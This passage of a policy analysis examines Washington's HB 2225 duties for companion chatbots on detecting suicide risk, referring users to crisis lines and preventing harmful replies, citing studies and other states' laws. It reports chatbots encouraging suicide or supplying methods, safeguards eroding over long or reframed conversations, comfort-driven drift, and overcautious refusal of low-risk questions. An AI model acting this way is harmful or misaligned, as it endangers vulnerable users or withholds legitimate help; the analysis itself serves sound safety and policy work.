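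Experts also disagree about the right answers. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging replies rather than users' messages, but deciding whether an ambiguous message is suicidal takes much the same kind of judgement. A detector can't be much more accurate than the people who wrote the labels.

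The posts don't give separate results for slang or for languages other than English either. This matters because the act covers every user in Washington, whatever language they write in. An English keyword list would find nothing in a Spanish message. A large language model would do far better, but an operator shouldn't assume that it works equally well in Spanish, Vietnamese and English. Under a reasonableness standard, it seems modest to expect a company to test detection in each language it offers its chatbot in.

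### Why most alerts may be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce more false alerts than true ones, because so few users are at risk. If a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.15% of them are at risk, as in OpenAI's estimate, then 1,500 are at risk and 998,500 are not. A detector with 90% sensitivity would catch 1,350 of the 1,500 and miss 150.

At 99% specificity, it wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only 1,350 of its 11,335 alerts (12%) are correct. At 99.9% specificity, false alerts fall to about 1,000, and 57% of alerts are correct. The table adds two variations, and every row assumes 90% sensitivity.

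| What the detector checks | Share at risk | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 users | 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 users | 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 users | 1% | 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 messages | 0.05% | 99.9% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |

These figures are illustrative and don't measure any product. The 0.15% is uncertain because OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and in its May 2026 post it called such cases uncommon without giving a new figure. The 0.15% also includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. Washington's act also covers passing wishes to die, self-injury without suicidal intent and eating disorders, so the share of users whom an operator has to look for is surely higher. The third row uses 1%,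 a figure chosen only for the example. Nearly half of the alerts are then correct, although the detector is no better than in the first row.

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Checking each message separately also gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has an almost 10% chance of setting off at least one false alert. An operator that advertises "99.9% specificity" should therefore say whether the figure applies to messages, conversations or people.

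OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

How many false alerts are acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. If it only shows a message with a hotline number, 9,985 unnecessary messages may be acceptable to reach 1,350 people. Anthropic similarly tells users that it would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it. If an alert leads a stranger to read the conversation or notifies a relative, the same error rate would be very hard to defend.

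An operator can reduce false alerts by checking in two stages. Suppose a second, more careful check reviews the 11,335 alerts from the first row, keeps 95% of the true ones and discards 95% of the false ones. About 1,280 true alerts and 500 false ones remain, so 72% are now correct, but the system catches about 85% of the people at risk instead of 90%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the two checks would often misjudge the same messages. A sensible design might show a hotline number after the first check and reserve anything more intrusive for cases the second check confirms.

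Washington's act sets no limit on false alerts. A court applying it would therefore be more likely to focus on the 150 people the detector missed than on false alerts, which gives operators a legal reason to set their thresholds low. Colorado's August draft would give them some reason to set thresholds higher, because they would have to report what share of their referrals went to users who were really at risk.

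### Four hard cases

A novelist asks for help with a chapter in which the main character decides to end her life. Strictly, the act doesn't require the operator to detect this, since the protocol concerns suicidal ideation and self-harm "by users" and the character isn't a user. But a user in danger can present their own thoughts as a character's, and a detector that ignored all fiction would miss them. Anthropic's systems deliberately include fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm in what they detect, though this will mildly annoy the novelist. The detector should assign a higher risk if the questions move from the character's state of mind to practical details that no reader would need, or if the novelist says the character's life is much like their own.

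A mother might write that her son killed himself in March and that she still can't go into his room. A keyword list will flag the message, although she has expressed grief and no wish to die. If she adds that she just wants to be with him again, it is much less clear whether she wants to die, and the chatbot could reasonably ask. Anthropic's detection also covers people seeking guidance on how to help someone else in distress and, more broadly, moments when support may be useful. Flagging the mother's grief as suicide risk is technically a false alarm, but it may do some good, since 988 takes calls about any kind of emotional distress.

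If an office worker writes "If this budget meeting goes on any longer I'm going to kill myself", almost everyone would take it as a joke, and a classifier trained on ordinary conversation should learn to do the same. But people also joke about suicide when they mean it, to see how the listener reacts. One such remark in a cheerful chat is probably not a sign of risk, but the fifth in a week from someone who has also stopped sleeping should be taken more seriously, and a system can only recognise that pattern if it looks at more than one message. Colorado's August draft suggests that operators explain how they tell genuine risk from figurative language, and it would be sensible for Washington operators to prepare an explanation too.

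Gluck doubts that operators can easily separate harmful language about eating from benign health talk. For example, a user who asks for a strict diet plan with a very low daily calorie limit may be following a doctor's advice or preparing for a boxing match. A request for a diet is not in itself an expression of an eating disorder, and a chatbot that treated every dieter as ill would be useless for help with dieting. The detector needs other signs, such as the user already being underweight, hiding meals from their family, making themselves vomit or describing terror at gaining a little weight.

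DRG News reported in September 2025 that Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing disordered eating with teenagers and directing them to expert resources instead. This blunter approach avoids some of the fine distinctions, but Meta still has to decide which conversations are about disordered eating. A block would be much too broad for adults, who make up many of the people asking about weight loss.

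### The privacy objection

An operator has to check everyone's conversations to find the few users at risk. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, some because they believe nobody is watching. If they learn that software is looking for signs of suicide, they may stop mentioning it, and then the chatbot can't help them. A record that a company flagged someone as suicidal is also sensitive, because it could leak or a lawyer could demand it in a custody dispute. Based on the figures above, most of these records might be about people who were never at risk.

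An automatic check needn't expose the conversation to any new person, because the chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. That answers part of the privacy concern, but what the company stores and whom it tells matter more. Anthropic says it doesn't send Claude conversations to helplines. In September 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Washington's act requires neither step, and its yearly count of referrals needs only a running total, without names.

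The reply is weaker for the more capable systems, because connecting a remark made on Monday with one made on Thursday requires the company to keep some note of the first. Even a short, factual safety summary is a note about a user's mental state. The notes can also contain mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Human review catches such errors, but it means letting a stranger read the conversation.

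Operators can reduce the intrusion by deleting flags quickly, limiting who can see them and telling users in advance how detection works. The act requires only the last, by making operators publish their protocol. It doesn't limit how long an operator may keep a record that it flagged a user as suicidal.

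## Referring a user to crisis help

When a system flags a message as possibly suicidal, HB 2225 requires the operator to provide "automated or human-mediated responses that refer users to appropriate crisis resources", which must include a suicide hotline or crisis text line. A short automatic message with the number 988 would normally be enough.

Telling a user "Please talk to someone you trust" would not be enough, because it names no crisis service. Listing helplines in a settings menu would not be enough either, because the list doesn't respond to what the user wrote. The act doesn't expressly require a phone number or a link, but an operator that told a suicidal person to contact a hotline and left them to look up the number would struggle to call that appropriate. The clause also sets no deadline, but the protocol exists to address what the user has just written, so the referral presumably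 has to come in the conversation and not by email the next day.

The operator can have a separate system display a banner, have the chatbot give the referral in words that fit what the user said, or do both. The legislature didn't define "human-mediated", but the phrase would cover a trained employee who writes the reply or approves it before it goes out. If an employee takes over, the app should tell the user, because its earlier notices said the other party was not human.

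### What the operator may leave undone

Because of the word "or", a human never has to join the conversation. The act doesn't require the operator to call emergency services, even if the user describes an attempt in progress, or to tell a child's parents. The chatbot can keep talking after the referral. If the user writes the same thing an hour later, the operator has to make at most a second referral, and it never has to find out whether the user contacted anyone.

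Several of these omissions are defensible. An operator often doesn't know where a user is. If only 12% of alerts were correct, as in the earlier example, automatic emergency calls would send police or paramedics mostly to people who were never in danger. Ending the chat would leave someone alone at a bad moment. The lack of any further step for a user who keeps talking about suicide is harder to defend. The first referral wasn't enough for that user, and a more careful second reply takes the operator little effort.

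A plaintiff could argue that section 5 requires escalation because its opening words call for a protocol for "detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation, and showing someone the same referral box twenty times doesn't address it. That is a fair reading of ordinary English, but the legal argument is weak because the legislature went on to list what the protocol must contain. Georgia's legislature used the same two verbs and still listed escalation separately, which suggests that drafters don't take "addressing" to include it.

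### Further steps in Oregon, Colorado and Georgia

Three other states require operators to do more when the danger continues or looks severe.

| State | First response | Further response |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Referral to appropriate crisis resources, including a hotline or text line | None required |
| Oregon | Referral to 988 with contact details and a link, or to a youth line if the operator identifies the user as under 25 | Additional intervention for a user who continues, based on clinical best practices and expertise |
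| Colorado | Referral to a crisis service provider | Escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators |
| Georgia | Referral to appropriate crisis resources, including 988 or a comparable service | Escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators |

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540*, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is the closest law to Washington's. It has nearly the same three-part protocol but adds a fourth item, escalation, in eight words. Washington's legislators could have added escalation too without changing the rest of section 5. But Georgia's protocol is narrower because it concerns "severe harm", meaning significant injury, and "related emotional crises".

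An earlier version of Oregon's bill, *A-Eng. SB 1546*, would have required the chatbot to keep responding with the 988 details until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. A user could have ended the messages by hiding those thoughts. The enacted law replaced this with a duty to provide "additional intervention". Gluck points out that the law doesn't define the phrase, so operators can't tell whether they must do more than supply resources.

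Colorado's law has the same gap. In July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit, asked the state's attorney general to say what escalation entails and when it begins. FPF's *Colorado ADM Chatbot Comment Letter* (2026) contrasts a user who makes one ambiguous statement of distress with one who repeatedly expresses suicidal thoughts or asks for instructions. It also warns against rules implying that an operator can know for certain who is suicidal.

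The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defines "repeated" and "severe" crisis indicators but doesn't prescribe what an operator must do after detecting them. Indicators are "repeated" if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service, and "severe" if an evidence-based method shows a heightened level of risk. The department suggests that operators explain in their annual reports when they send a case to a human reviewer, what threshold they use, and when they would contact emergency services. Operators might also have to explain any case in which they detected a risk but offered no crisis resource and involved no human.

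Washington's act doesn't mention police, but the sheriff would be hard to defend as an "appropriate" resource for a suicidal teenager when 988 exists. The April text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) allowed referrals to a hotline, a text line or another crisis service, "but not including a law enforcement agency". That wording limited where the chatbot could send the user, but it did not clearly stop the company from calling the police itself.

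### One conversation under two protocols

Suppose Dana, who is 17 and lives in Spokane, talks most nights to a companion character called Rowan. One evening she writes that she has been thinking about not being alive anymore.

Under a bare-minimum protocol, a classifier flags Dana's message and the app shows her a box with the 988 number. Rowan then says something kind and asks about her day. Dana replies that she doesn't want to talk to strangers, and the box appears again. They chat about music until she falls asleep, and the operator does nothing more. The operator has detected the danger and referred her twice, so it has probably complied with section 5, as long as it also has reasonable safeguards against harmful replies.

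A fuller protocol would begin with the same number, but the chatbot would drop the Rowan character and ask Dana plainly whether she is thinking about killing herself. It would tell her she can text 988 if she doesn't want anyone in the house to hear her, and offer a button that opens the message. When she says she doesn't want to talk to strangers, it would ask what worries her. If she is afraid that the police will come, the chatbot could tell her that counsellors rarely send emergency services, without promising that they never do. It could also suggest a line answered by other teenagers.

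If she returned to the subject after midnight, that would count as a repeated sign of crisis under the protocol. A trained reviewer might read the exchange and decide whether someone else needed to know. Meanwhile, the chatbot would stay in the conversation, but it would not go back to playing Rowan as though nothing had happened.

The operator would have to be careful with the next day's follow-up. If it knows that Dana is a minor, section 4 requires it to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques, the first of which is "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". A message from Rowan saying that he had been worried about her all day looks much like this technique. The ban concerns techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship, so a plain message from the company, repeating the crisis numbers and inviting her to contact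 a person, should be safe. But a cautious lawyer might advise against any follow-up, which would be unfortunate because the rule is meant to protect her.

### Appropriate for whom

The legislature left "appropriate" undefined. 988 is a sensible default for most users, but for some it may not be the best choice or may not work.

Many teenagers would rather text than phone, and some would rather talk to another teenager than to an adult. Oregon's law lets the chatbot offer an accredited youth line in place of 988. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps* describes the state's existing line, YouthLine, where young people can call, text or chat with trained peers. Washington has a similar service, Teen Link, but teenagers answer it only in the evening, so an operator that offered it to Dana at one in the morning would need to offer 988 as well.

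The 988 Lifeline has interpreters for people who phone, but its text and chat services operate in English and Spanish. A user who writes in Vietnamese, for example, needs the voice number and should be told that an interpreter is available.

The act mostly doesn't cover users abroad, probably not even a Seattle resident on holiday in Lisbon. But 988 is an American number, so an operator with users in many countries can't give it to all of them. Anthropic gets its helpline listings from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of services in more than 170 countries. A small operator could use a similar directory, or ask users where they are before giving a number.

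Eating disorders fit the referral clause least well. The clause is most naturally read as calling for a referral once the operator detects an eating disorder. But someone who has been making themselves vomit for months may not be suicidal, and may find a suicide hotline number baffling or insulting. A specialist helpline is the better resource, with 988 alongside it because under the act the resources include a hotline or text line. Operators also need to check that the helpline's number works. The National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline in 2023, and a language model trained on older web pages could easily still recommend it. A user who describes fainting or chest pain needs medical care before counselling.

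### How often chatbots refer

Companion apps performed very poorly in the best comparison of different kinds of chatbot. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) posed as teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault, or a drug or alcohol problem. They tested 25 chatbots, some of them general assistants and the rest companions. The general assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time and made referrals 73% of the time, compared with 22% and 11% for the companions.

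These are small samples, and the researchers' scripted messages may not resemble what a frightened 15-year-old would write. Companies have also replaced many of the models since. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to what companion apps do in December 2026, but it shows what they did when nothing required them to refer users to crisis help. It also suggests that many companion apps would have to build a referral system almost from scratch, whereas a company with a good general assistant may only need to document and tidy up what it already does.

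Claude did well in Common Sense Media's 2026 test, described earlier, but that test covered no other products, and Claude is not the kind of product that did worst in 2025.

Chatbots look worse in surveys of users. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group, cites a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open* of young Americans who had asked generative AI for mental-health advice. More than 40% said it had never directed them to professional help or crisis resources. This sounds worse than it is, because the group must include many people who asked about exam nerves or a break-up and didn't need a crisis line. Judging the chatbots would require the corresponding percentage for users who had mentioned suicide.

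### Whether a referral helps

A referral can save someone only if they contact the service and it helps them. Researchers know more about whether crisis services help than about whether people contact them after a referral.

*An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) studied 1,085 suicidal people who phoned American crisis lines. Counsellors assessed them at the start and end of the call, and the researchers followed up with 380 of them some weeks later. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call, and hopelessness and pain fell further in the following weeks. At follow-up, the researchers asked an open question about what the call had done for them, and about 12% said it had stopped them from killing or harming themselves.

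The study had no comparison group. People tend to phone when they feel at their worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway, and those who agreed to a second interview may have been the ones who liked the first call. No ethics board would let researchers turn suicidal callers away at random. The closest substitute is a trial of counsellor training, *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013), which randomised when crisis centres received a suicide-intervention course. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors seemed less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call. This is good evidence that what a counsellor does makes a difference, though the trial didn't measure the effect of having a hotline.

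Both studies predate 988, which replaced the Lifeline's old ten-digit number in July 2022. They also concern people who had already decided to call. A chatbot user who receives a referral has not made that decision and may have opened the app to avoid calling.

A randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app, came much closer to the situation that Washington's law creates. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used classifiers to find posts that signalled a crisis, and the app offered crisis services to the people who wrote them. Only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to use the services. The reasons people chose most often for holding back were that they just wanted to chat and that their thoughts were too intense.

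The researchers randomly assigned some users to an extra, brief automated exchange that asked what was putting them off using crisis services and responded to that concern. A few hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had used a crisis service. Among those who replied, use was 23% higher in the group that had received the extra exchange. Only 41.3% replied, their answers were self-reported, and the trial measured contact with services, not whether users were safer afterwards. Even so, it is the most useful single result for an operator deciding what to write in a crisis referral message.

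In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million weekly users, the detector correctly flagged 1,350 people. If they were like Koko's users, 21.8% of them, or about 290, would say they were very likely to use the referral. Some of those people would not follow through, and some of the others would. If a law aims only to get a crisis line's number on the screen, most of the possible benefit therefore depends on how the operator words the referral.

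Research on people who used chatbots while in distress has mostly been about the conversation itself. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. This figure can't show that the app prevented suicides, because it comes from existing users' accounts of their own experience, and people the app had harmed were less likely to be in the sample. The finding is still a reason for caution about any protocol that shuts the conversation down at the first mention of suicide.

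### When a referral feels like a brush-off

When a user confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and gets a phone number in return, the reply amounts to "tell somebody else", even though the user chose to tell the chatbot. After two or three identical crisis messages, they may conclude that being honest only brings more of them and stop mentioning suicide. *"It Happened to Be the Perfect Thing"* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), based on interviews with 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health, found that safety messages could disrupt what users otherwise experienced as a sanctuary.

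The referral can also become a formality for the company. Once the company has shown the crisis line's number, it has a record of doing so, and the act requires nothing further. An operator might reasonably fear being blamed if a more ambitious response went wrong, and so do no more than show the number.

I don't think this objection defeats the duty, but it does say a good deal about how to carry it out.

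Particular worries put Koko's users off seeking help, and a few automated questions about those worries made them more likely to seek it. A chatbot can give the user a crisis line's number and also continue the conversation. Removing the referral wouldn't help people who would have called, and a banner barely inconveniences those who ignore it.

Referring a user to crisis help may not prevent a death or a lawsuit over it, as a case against Google illustrates. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his family sued the company in March 2026. The suit alleges that he had developed a relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini, and that it encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence. Google responded that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini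 had referred him to a crisis hotline.

The family's claims are allegations, and the referral is Google's account. Both could be true, because a chatbot can show a hotline number and then return to a story that makes the number seem irrelevant. Under a law like Washington's, proof of the referral would help Google show that it followed one part of the protocol, but wouldn't settle whether it had reasonable safeguards against harmful replies. The case can't show that referrals don't work, since people who call a hotline and recover have no reason to sue. But it does suggest a need to examine what the chatbot said in the minutes after each referral, which a count of referrals doesn't include.

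### Trusted contacts and parental alerts

Besides giving a hotline number, some companies now involve someone who knows the user. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, described earlier, avoids the worst of the privacy problem because the user picks the person and agrees in advance. But it doesn't help users who never set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and if the company's systems detect possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company said then that it was also working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

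Unlike a hotline number, an alert to a parent can bring help without the teenager having to ask for it. The parent can sit with the child, remove dangerous things from the house and drive to a hospital. For a child like Dana, who refuses to contact strangers, an alert may be the only further step that brings in another person that night.

For other children, alerting a parent could make things worse. The parent may be violent or the cause of the distress, and a teenager who knows that the app reports to their parents may tell it nothing. Washington already lets people aged 13 and over get outpatient mental-health treatment without a parent's consent, partly because some would otherwise go untreated. A law requiring every operator to alert parents would be in tension with that policy. Leaving alerts optional avoids the conflict, but it also allows a companion app to offer none.

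An operator that offers alerts should have a human check each case first and let reviewers withhold the alert if the conversation suggests that home is unsafe. When the accounts are linked, the operator should also tell the teenager how alerts work.

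## Preventing replies that encourage or explain self-harm

A crisis referral doesn't control what the chatbot writes next, so the protocol must also include reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm".

The clause mentions only self-harm, but HB 2225 defines self-harm to include injury meant to cause death, so the clause also covers instructions for suicide. It isn't limited to users the detector has flagged. Someone who asks for instructions in a calm, curious tone may never trigger an alert, so an operator that checks replies only after alerts could miss the request.

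### Two changes to the first draft

The bill that the Washington State Legislature received in December 2025 was stricter in two respects.

| | Bill as filed | Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must do | "Prevent" the content | Take "reasonable measures to prevent" it |
| Which descriptions count | "describing self-harm" | "describing how to commit self-harm" |

The House committee kept the original wording. Both changes first appear in the text the House passed on 17 February, and the Senate did not alter them.

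The words "reasonable measures" allow for occasional failure. A plaintiff has to show that the safeguards themselves were poor, for instance because the operator never tested them or left a known workaround unfixed for months. An operator that takes no measures can't defend itself by arguing that the result was unforeseeable.

The words "how to commit" allow a chatbot to describe self-harm as long as it doesn't explain how to do it. It can tell a worried friend that some people injure themselves to relieve distress, list warning signs, or say how suicide rates have changed. The bill's wording as filed arguably barred all of these replies.

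Some answers fall between describing self-harm and explaining how to do it. For example, a ranking of self-harm methods by how often they are fatal contains no instructions, but it would help someone choose a method, and a court would probably treat it as part of explaining how to self-harm.

### Chatbots may discuss suicide

The act's duty concerns encouragement and instructions, as Mayer Brown correctly says. The act does not ban companion chatbots from talking about subjects likely to upset users, although Fisher Phillips tells businesses that it does, and gives suicide, self-harm and eating disorders as examples.

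The legislature used the word "discuss" elsewhere in the act, in the exclusion for video-game characters, which applies only to characters that "cannot discuss" mental health or self-harm. That condition separates game characters from chatbots that can talk about these topics, and it would make little sense if every companion chatbot had to avoid them.

The mistaken idea that HB 2225 rules out any discussion of self-harm may come from California's SB 243, which calls for a protocol to prevent the production of suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content. That wording is much closer to ruling out the subject. Washington borrowed a good deal from California's law but did not adopt that wording.

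The error matters because Fisher Phillips also advises companies to use filters to stop their bots from having such conversations. A chatbot built on that advice couldn't ask a user whether they were thinking about suicide.

### Encouraging, instructing, agreeing, staying neutral and discussing

Suppose a user writes, "My kids would be better off if I were dead." A chatbot that calls the user brave for facing this, or asks what they are waiting for, is encouraging self-harm. A reply that explains how to self-harm is also covered regardless of its tone, even if it begins by begging the user not to act.

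Agreement is harder to classify. If a user says their children would be better off without them, replying "You may be right about that" doesn't tell the user to do anything, but it confirms the belief that makes suicide seem reasonable. A court could well call it encouragement when it comes from a companion the user trusts. The chatbot can acknowledge the feeling without agreeing, for example by saying that the user sounds exhausted but that it doesn't believe the children would be better off.

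The act doesn't require a chatbot to argue against suicide, so a neutral reply isn't a violation in itself, but the context can turn it into encouragement. For example, "That's your decision, and I respect it" is harmless in a debate about assisted-dying laws but sounds like permission to someone who has just described a suicide plan for tonight.

The act allows discussion, which covers nearly everything else, including asking the user directly about suicide, listening, talking through what has made this week worse, and explaining what happens on a hotline call.

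### Where particular requests fall

The chatbot can still help the novelist whose chapter set off the detector earlier by writing the character's last evening, her reasoning and her sister's grief. The act has no exception for fiction, so the chatbot should leave out any detail that would work as instructions outside the book. A scene seldom needs such detail. Fiction is less of a justification in a companion app, where the character speaks to the user. If Rowan, the companion from the earlier example, said how peaceful death would be, those words would be addressed to Dana herself.

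A student writing an essay might ask why Cato the Younger killed himself instead of accepting Caesar's mercy. The chatbot can explain the politics and the Stoic philosophy and, without encouraging anyone to copy him, report that later Romans admired him. A passing mention of how he died, like those in textbooks, probably isn't "describing how to commit" self-harm, but the student doesn't need it for the essay.

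A father who has read his daughter's diary asks a chatbot what he should lock away tonight. He needs specifics, but a list of dangerous household items could also help someone who wants to use them for self-harm. The chatbot can name what to remove without comparing how dangerous the items are or giving quantities. That answer helps protect the daughter, and if she were the one asking, it would tell her little she couldn't work out herself.

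A woman who stopped injuring herself two years ago might want to talk about what helped. The act lets the chatbot talk with her about urges, shame, scars and what she does now instead. The chatbot has no reason to ask exactly how she used to hurt herself, and it shouldn't repeat those details if she mentions them.

The act is least clear about calorie targets, such as when someone with anorexia asks for a daily limit that will make her lose weight faster. It mentions eating disorders only in the clause on detection. A plaintiff would argue that the mention also covers replies, and the operator would argue that it doesn't. The operator's reading is closer to the text, but the defence would be uncomfortable because the operator would be admitting that it had to detect the disorder and then supplied the target. The chatbot should decline to give a number, explain why, and offer to talk about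 what is behind the request. It shouldn't refuse to discuss food at all, since people in treatment often follow a meal plan and may want help keeping to it.

### How operators shape replies

The first step is to train the model by showing it examples of good replies, or by rewarding the replies that graders prefer, until it tends to produce similar ones. Training affects every conversation, but it can only make harmful replies less likely. A start-up that rents a model from an AI lab has limited ability to retrain it.

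The start-up does control the system prompt, which costs little and takes minutes to change. In a companion app, however, the same prompt describes the character, and an instruction to "always take the user's side" conflicts with one to "disagree when the user says they deserve to die".

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 125 configurations of 33 models through the same 200 simulated cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns, and compared default instructions with therapeutic ones. The therapeutic instructions mainly helped the weaker models. An operator with a weak model can therefore benefit from a careful prompt, though choosing a better model may help more.

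An output classifier is a second model that checks a reply before the user sees it, and can block or replace it. It is well suited to catching instructions for self-harm, which look much the same whoever asks for them. Encouragement is harder to catch because the same words, such as "You're ready", could refer to a driving test or a suicide attempt, so the classifier also needs the preceding conversation. Like a classifier that screens users' messages, it has to balance missed harmful replies against false alarms. Most chatbots display their replies as they generate them, so the operator must either delay the reply or remove text the user has already begun to read.

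Developers can also train a model to give a safer partial answer, as in the father's case. OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* describes a method called safe completions, which teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model may answer in general terms when full detail would be dangerous. The user still gets something useful, and the operator doesn't have to work out whether the user's stated reason for asking is true.

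Finally, the operator can hand the conversation to a more careful model. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The extra reasoning may not help, since Vowels and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings brought no improvement on average. The handover may still help if the second model is better trained for these conversations. In a companion app, it could also unsettle the user because the companion would suddenly sound different.

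### Single questions in 2025

Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, led a 2025 study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. He and his colleagues wrote 30 questions at five levels of risk and put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had rated the risk of each question, McBain explained in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025).

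FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reports that all three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions and usually suggested a professional, a friend or a hotline. ChatGPT directly answered questions at the next risk level down 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. It answered one question about lethality every time.

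The chatbots were also too cautious with some questions, including those from people looking for therapeutic help. McBain recalled that Gemini generally didn't answer any questions, even when the risk was low. It was too cautious with users asking for basic statistics, while ChatGPT was not cautious enough with users asking about lethality.

The 78% isn't a rate of violations under a law like Washington's, because a chatbot can answer some questions that worry clinicians without explaining how to self-harm. The researchers also counted whether a chatbot answered directly, not whether the answer was good. They asked one question at a time, whereas people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours.

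### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the same August 2025 post. It said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation got longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that went against its safeguards.

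Several things probably contribute. A model tends to stay consistent with its own messages, as described earlier. The operator's instructions make up most of the text the model works from at the start, but only a small part after 300 messages. In a very long chat, the model may also lose access to the earliest messages, including the one where the user first disclosed the danger.

Even a safeguard that works equally well throughout a conversation is more likely to fail at least once in a long one, because each reply is another chance to fail. If 3% of a chatbot's replies were harmful, independently of one another, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 46% in 20 replies (1 − 0.97^20) and about 95% in 100. A chatbot that replies safely to 97% of single test messages can therefore still fail many of its heaviest users.

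Experiments have also found that safeguards weaken during a conversation, sometimes after very few messages. *TAF-MED* (2026) concerns a related problem, people who say they intend to treat their own illness. In 4,000 three-turn conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1%. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. Follow-ups that presented the request as educational weakened safeguards far more than those about obtaining a drug, so reframing a request can be enough to get an unsafe reply.

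*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three leading models in long mental-health conversations. The models overstepped a boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the simulated user followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 when the user adapted to each reply. Cheng attributes the drift to the models' attempts to comfort the user. The boundaries weren't limited to self-harm, so these averages don't measure how soon a chatbot encourages suicide.

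OpenAI has reported progress since its admission, based on its own measurements. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, and in 2026 it added the safety summaries described earlier.

### Current models over many turns

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) compared companion apps with general assistants under the same conditions. A language model played six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, each either having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. The researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 turns from the products' public versions. Another model labelled each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five such labels.

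| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful labels |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one harmful label in 46.7% of conversations. The "Therapist" persona did no better than the "Bully Cheerleader", so an operator shouldn't assume that a caring persona makes replies safe.

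The nine behaviours go well beyond Washington's duty, since they include shaming the user and taking the place of professional care. A narrower and more relevant result is that in 170 (71%) of the 240 conversations between a companion app and a user planning suicide, the app glorified self-harm, moved the user closer to acting or supplied harmful methods. A court could treat any of these as encouragement or instruction.

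Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations, yet it was among the most harmful products. An operator could therefore detect crises very well and still fail the duty to prevent harmful replies.

These numbers have weaknesses. The labelling model, GPT-5.4, is made by the same company as GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the label definitions but not the model's decisions about particular conversations. The simulated users were written for Singapore, and some used Singlish, which may have confused some products. But moderate labelling errors would not easily account for the gap between 10% and 92.5%.

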